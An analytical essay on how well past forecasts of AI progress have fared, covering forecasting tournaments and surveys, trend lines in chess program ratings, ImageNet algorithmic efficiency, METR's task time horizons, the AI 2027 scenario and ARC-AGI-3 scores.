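In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

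By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened in AI | Specialists, percent | Superforecasters, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
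| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal level at the maths olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

The superforecasters did worse on every row, even though the two groups were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes a year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

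On these questions, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. In 2022, the general record of people who expect fast progress wouldn't have helped you much in deciding whether to trust the specialists.

If the four AI results were independent, multiplying the specialists' probabilities would give a combined chance of about 1 in 500, and multiplying the superforecasters' would give about 1 in 32,000. But a model that gets better at MATH will probably get better at olympiad problems too. If the four results were as closely linked as possible, the combined chance would equal the lowest of the four individual probabilities, which was 8.6 percent for specialists and 2.3 percent for superforecasters. The true figure for each group lies between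 these extremes. Giving 2.3 percent to something that happens is a bad miss for a superforecaster, but a far smaller one than giving it 1 in 32,000.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the top sixth.

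### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's yearly survey of AI forecasts drew 421 people for 2025, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter. The group expected very rapid progress, with half forecasting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If people are surprised by AI because they underestimate it, this group should have been less surprised.

Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the year-end scores. The five benchmarks cover machine-learning research (RE-Bench), fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified), computer security contests (Cybench), simple computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

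| Benchmark | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

These are good forecasts. The prediction that FrontierMath scores would rise from 2 to 40 percent in a year was almost exactly right, though it might have sounded reckless when it was made.

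The starting scores make the forecasts look a little better than they were, though. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best results to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents saw the new numbers and others may not have. Measured from o3's score, the SWE-bench forecast implied a gain of 16.3 points, almost twice the actual gain of 9.2. Epoch AI considers the forecast of 88 percent fairly close to the actual 80.9 percent, which is true of the final scores but not of the gains after o3.

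Respondents' main underestimate was of scores on Cybench, a computer security test. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some described the test as hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at computer security would bring them more scrutiny.

The group did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. It expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the true starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the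 error.

Forecasts of public concern, however, were too high. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. People who follow AI closely seem to have overestimated how much others would worry about it.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60 percent for computer security, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and takes the average:

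(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

Lower scores are better, and someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The group did no better than that, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys scientists, economists, people from industry and high-performing forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The general public expects even less progress, and gave lower forecasts than the experts on 71 percent of the questions.

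A forecast about mathematics from the institute's experts already looks too cautious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that they gave a 50 percent chance that AI models would score 55 percent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The forecast was about easier problems, and it would be very odd for a model to fail on almost half of those when it can solve nearly all the hardest ones.

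The experts also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. In 2025, a quarter of them gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of mathematical questions, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Whether or not AI solves one by then, at least a quarter of the experts will have given the actual outcome a chance of 30 percent or less.

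The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

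The experts' answers imply a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), not an even chance, so the even-odds date is later. The 40 percent is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of separate answers. The 2050 date also conflicts less than it seems to with the 2032 on Metaculus and the 2042 in Grace's latest survey, because all three use different definitions. Still, people who want an early or a late date can find a respectable source for either.

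The panel's wording has already caused one error. To settle vague questions, the organisers asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI's progress. On average, the experts expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030, but the report first gave this figure as the probability of that scenario. A comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* welcomes the correction. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability. For example, an expert who is certain that 23 of 100 panellists will choose "rapid", and the other 77 something slower, would answer 23 percent while thinking it impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

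### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low since about 2019, with SWE-bench in 2025 the clearest exception. The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, which were about general intelligence, were much too optimistic. At most, this record supports raising forecasts of scores on recent benchmarks, and that adjustment doesn't apply to forecasts of when machines will be able to do every job.

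Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have erred in both directions. Hinton's forecast for radiology and the promises about driverless cars overestimated those effects, but AI revenue in 2025 was nearly double what a very optimistic group expected. Alexander warns that people treat uncertainty as if forecasts could be wrong in only one direction. People rightly remember forecasters who missed sudden progress if they expect AI soon, and forecasters who fell for hype if they expect it late.

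Part of forecasters' apparent tendency to underestimate progress comes from when people check the forecasts. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten milestones an even chance of arriving by 2030, and five arrive before then and five after. Someone who checks in 2025 finds two or three early arrivals and nothing late, and concludes that the forecasters expected too little progress. Alexander's check of the 2022 survey has this problem. Questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date avoid it, because they resolve on that date whether progress is fast or slow. Forecasts of scores for 2025 were still too low on four of five benchmarks, though only barely on two of them.

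The choice of questions also affects how forecasts score. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks that developers already compete on, and competition helps raise scores quickly. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to improve scores on SWE-bench. Organisers are unlikely to pick a test that researchers have given up on, so forecasters rarely have the chance to overestimate progress on one.

The larger problem is that there are few separate events to learn from. A better language model can raise scores in mathematics, software and computer use at once, and Epoch AI notes that results on its five benchmarks tend to move together. Dozens of resolved questions from the past few years may therefore amount to one finding, that language models improved faster than most forecasters expected. Image classification after 2012 is arguably a second such case, but two cases are a weak basis for correcting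 a forecast about something else.

A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecast to trust. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to participants' beliefs about risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

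## When extending a trend line worked and when it failed

Most forecasters in the surveys and tournaments relied on judgment. The simplest alternative is to extend a trend line, which has produced at least one excellent forecast of AI progress. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that extending the line gave 1997 as the year a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Deep Blue beat him that year.

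Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception among mostly poor forecasts. They suggest that other forecasters did worse because their targets, such as "machine intelligence", were much vaguer than a chess rating.

### Chess ratings

The Elo system rates chess players by their results against other rated players. Counting a draw as half a point, a player rated x points above an opponent should score this share of the points:

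1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, whether the players are amateurs or grandmasters.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) and *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* (Regan) contain enough milestones to draw the trend line roughly.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | About 1500, an average tournament player |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's Chess 4 series | 2000 |
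| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

The straight line that best fits the first three points rises by 41 points a year and reaches 2800 in early 1998. With all five points, the line rises by 43 points a year and reaches 2800 in late 1996. Kasparov was the first person to pass 2800, but a forecaster in 1983 could have chosen nearly the same target, because Bobby Fischer had already reached 2785. Even with rounded ratings from different lists, that forecaster would have predicted the date to within a year, 14 years in advance.

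The trend line also did better than several famous opinions. Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40, as Norvig (2011) points out in *The Machine Age*. In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way," but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. The 1983 trend line reaches a rating of 2500, the usual grandmaster standard, around 1991.

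One sceptic, David Levy, a strong chess player with a rating of 2380, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. The 1983 trend line reaches his rating around 1988, and the computer Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

### Why the chess line held

Chess programs improved steadily, largely because computers did. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) reports that ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold. That growth is about 23 doublings, so ratings rose by an average of about 82 points per doubling.

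AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not find Moravec's sources for these ratings, but a separate calculation gives a similar result. In the 1970s, programmers found that searching one ply (one player's move) deeper added about 200 points. Each extra ply required examining about six times as many positions, even after the program skipped lines that couldn't affect its choice. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points. If computing speed doubles at regular intervals and each doubling adds about the same number of points, ratings rise in a straight line.

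Ratings on this scale could also keep rising beyond human level. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the best program had a rating of 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020. That is a gain of 47 points a year, almost the same as the 46 in Moravec's figures for 1956 to 1997. The one jump AI Impacts singles out on this list came in 2008. It equaled only four years of progress and coincided with faster test computers and a strong new program.

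There may still be a ceiling on ratings, because even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who knows how to draw. If today's best program could draw one game in five against perfect play, the perfect player would score at most 90 percent and be rated at most 382 points higher. Regan thinks the ceiling may be near. His own ratings, based on the quality of moves, show progress slowing, though they become less reliable above 3000.

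The 1997 date is also less clear-cut than it looks. Regan notes that a chart by Moravec puts Deep Blue's rating at only 2700 to 2750, well below the trend. A player rated 100 points below an opponent can still expect to score 36 percent and can win a six-game match. AI Impacts says machines became superhuman in 2006, when the best program's rating first exceeded the best human's. The textbook forecast was right about when a program would beat the champion, but nine years early about when one would have a higher rating than any human.

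### Forecasting chess from computer speed

In 1990, Hsu and colleagues, who had built Deep Thought, made a bolder forecast. They were designing a machine that would examine over a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. Since each extra ply of search multiplied the work by six, that speed would let the machine search about 3.9 plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, this would add nearly 800 points to Deep Thought's 2600 or so, giving a rating of 3400. They thought the machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

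It took five years longer. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu dates the new chip's first release to 1995 and its second to 1997. Deep Blue then played at a rating of roughly 2700 to 2850, far below 3400, partly because deeper searches bring smaller gains. The builders of Belle had already reported this for searches deeper than seven plies, in a book chapter that Hsu and colleagues list as further reading.

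Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech at the same university, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They wrote that searching deeper, without giving programs more chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Murray Campbell was a co-author of both papers. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections.

Extending the trend in chess programs' past ratings partly accounted for chip delays and diminishing returns, because both had affected earlier programs. The calculation based on speed didn't include either factor.

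### Progress in vision algorithms

Better software also helped chess programs. Regan describes an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast. Extrapolating from hardware alone would miss this kind of progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compared image classification neural networks tested on ImageNet and separated the gains due to better algorithms from those due to more computing power and data. They found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more computing power, and that they halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy about every nine months.

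If the computing needed halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of 16 over three years. But the 95 percent range for the halving time ran from 4 to 25 months, so the three-year reduction could be anywhere from a factor of 512 to less than 3. A forecaster who used only the central estimate would be far too confident.

This trend helps predict when today's accuracy will take little computing to reach. Predicting when a program will reach a new level of accuracy also requires knowing how much accuracy improves with each increase in computing. Nobody could have drawn this trend line in 2011, because it starts with neural networks that researchers hadn't yet tested on ImageNet.

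### METR's time horizon

The most influential trend line in AI today comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system it fits a curve that can be written as

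chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the system's 50 percent time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the system succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. It also found a doubling time of about three and a half months for 2024 and early 2025, but based this estimate on only a few systems.

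In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR repeated the exercise with more tasks. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes. Each doubling time implies a different horizon for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

*Horizon on 5 February 2026, starting from 60 minutes on 24 February 2025*

| Published | Data since | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
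|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| March 2025 | 2024 | About 3.5 months | 9.5 hours |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 14.8 hours |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, nearly four times what the 207-day trend implied. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20 percent. Taking another 20 percent off the 12 hours would still leave 9.6 hours, three times the forecast. The error is smaller in terms of time, since the 207-day trend reaches 12 hours in March 2027, about 13 months after Claude Opus 4.6 did.

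The start year matters because the pace changed. A line from 2019 averages several slow years with a fast recent period. A line from 2024 follows the recent pace better but uses fewer systems, so a temporary burst could look like a lasting change. In March 2025 the short trend was the better guide, but METR couldn't have known that then. The last three rows of the table use results from 2025, so they aren't forecasts. Later estimates lie between the extremes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon.

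METR's most recent measurements don't show which pace is right. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) says its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours, and it had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and b is 1, the formula predicts that a system with a 32-hour horizon will complete 67 percent of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon 80 percent. With ten such tasks, a difference of one or two successes decides whether the horizon appears to have doubled. METR also said in June that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and its tracker still had no later reading at the start of September.

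*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* extends the trend to projects that take a person a week. Going from a 60-minute horizon to a 40-hour one takes 5.3 doublings. The 207-day trend reaches 40 hours in March 2028, and the three-and-a-half-month trend in September 2026. The earlier date has passed, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether the forecast came true.

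A 40-hour horizon also wouldn't mean that a system could replace an employee for a week. The people METR timed often didn't know the code they were working on, and an employee who knew it might finish the same task much faster.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research. In the story, AI systems become better and faster than the best human programmers in March 2027. One of the supporting forecasts extended the trend in METR's 80 percent time horizon, using 15 minutes as the starting value.

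The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to ordinary exponential growth and about the same to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the later ones add up to a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or one second. The forecasters used the curve only up to a chosen threshold, but it still limits how late the forecast date can be, almost regardless of where AI stands today. They expected growth to accelerate because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. That is plausible, but it doesn't support making each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last rather than, say, 3 percent, which would stretch the 45 months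 to 150. The few recent results that suggested accelerating growth could equally have come from a single change of pace in 2024.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's own review from early 2026, compared the story with events. It estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the story, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the project had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but no system had reached that score by the end of the year.

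At 65 percent of the forecast speed, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 become 35, so superhuman programmers would arrive around March 2028. This correction is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters also graded their own forecast, though anyone can check the benchmark scores.

So over roughly the same period, METR's long-run trend was too slow and *AI 2027* was too fast.

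### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the puzzles, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 percent.

In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted about 40 percent for that day.

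In March there was no trend line to extend. A system that scored 0.50 percent could have been one improvement away from solving many of the puzzles or nowhere near it, since either kind of system would fail almost all of them. The score gave equally little support to a forecast of several years near zero and a forecast of 60 percent by autumn. Better evidence would have had to come from related tests on which systems were already scoring in the middle of the range.

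The September result also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A trend line from the March score on one harness to the September score on the other would therefore reflect the change in harness as well as any progress in the models.

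### What makes a line fail

A trend line based on too few data points is least reliable when those points are also close together. If the chess ratings for 1966 and 1983 were each wrong by 100 points, in opposite directions, the yearly gain would change by 12 points, or about 29 percent. If the ImageNet scores for 2010 and 2011 were each wrong by one point, also in opposite directions, the yearly gain of 2.4 points would change by 2, or 83 percent. That helps explain why extending a line through those two scores could give a date for human-level performance anywhere from 2020 to 2059.

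A different problem arises when a score has a maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the best models scored about 44 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 2020 and over 86 percent by 2024. A straight line through those scores passes the maximum of 100 percent in 2025. Extending the odds of a correct answer instead avoids this. The odds rose from 0.79 to 1 to about 6.1 to 1, nearly eight times as high. If they grow as much in the next four years, they will reach 48 to 1, or 98 percent. This method keeps the forecast below 100 percent, but it doesn't account for possible errors in the official answers, which would make real scores level off sooner.

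A change of method can break a trend, as AlexNet did when it overtook programs that had been improving by about one point a year. But a new method may not produce a jump if the old ones are still improving quickly. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself instead of relying on human-written rules for judging positions. AI Impacts puts its rating just below 3500, and the best program on the Swedish list had reached 3529 by 2019.

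The hardest failure to repair is a test that becomes too easy. Researchers usually replace it with problems that current systems can't solve, so the new scores start near zero, and forecasters lose the old trend and can't yet draw a new one. METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring in hours, as long as it finds people willing to spend days or weeks on each. Chess never had this problem, because each new program could play the previous best one.
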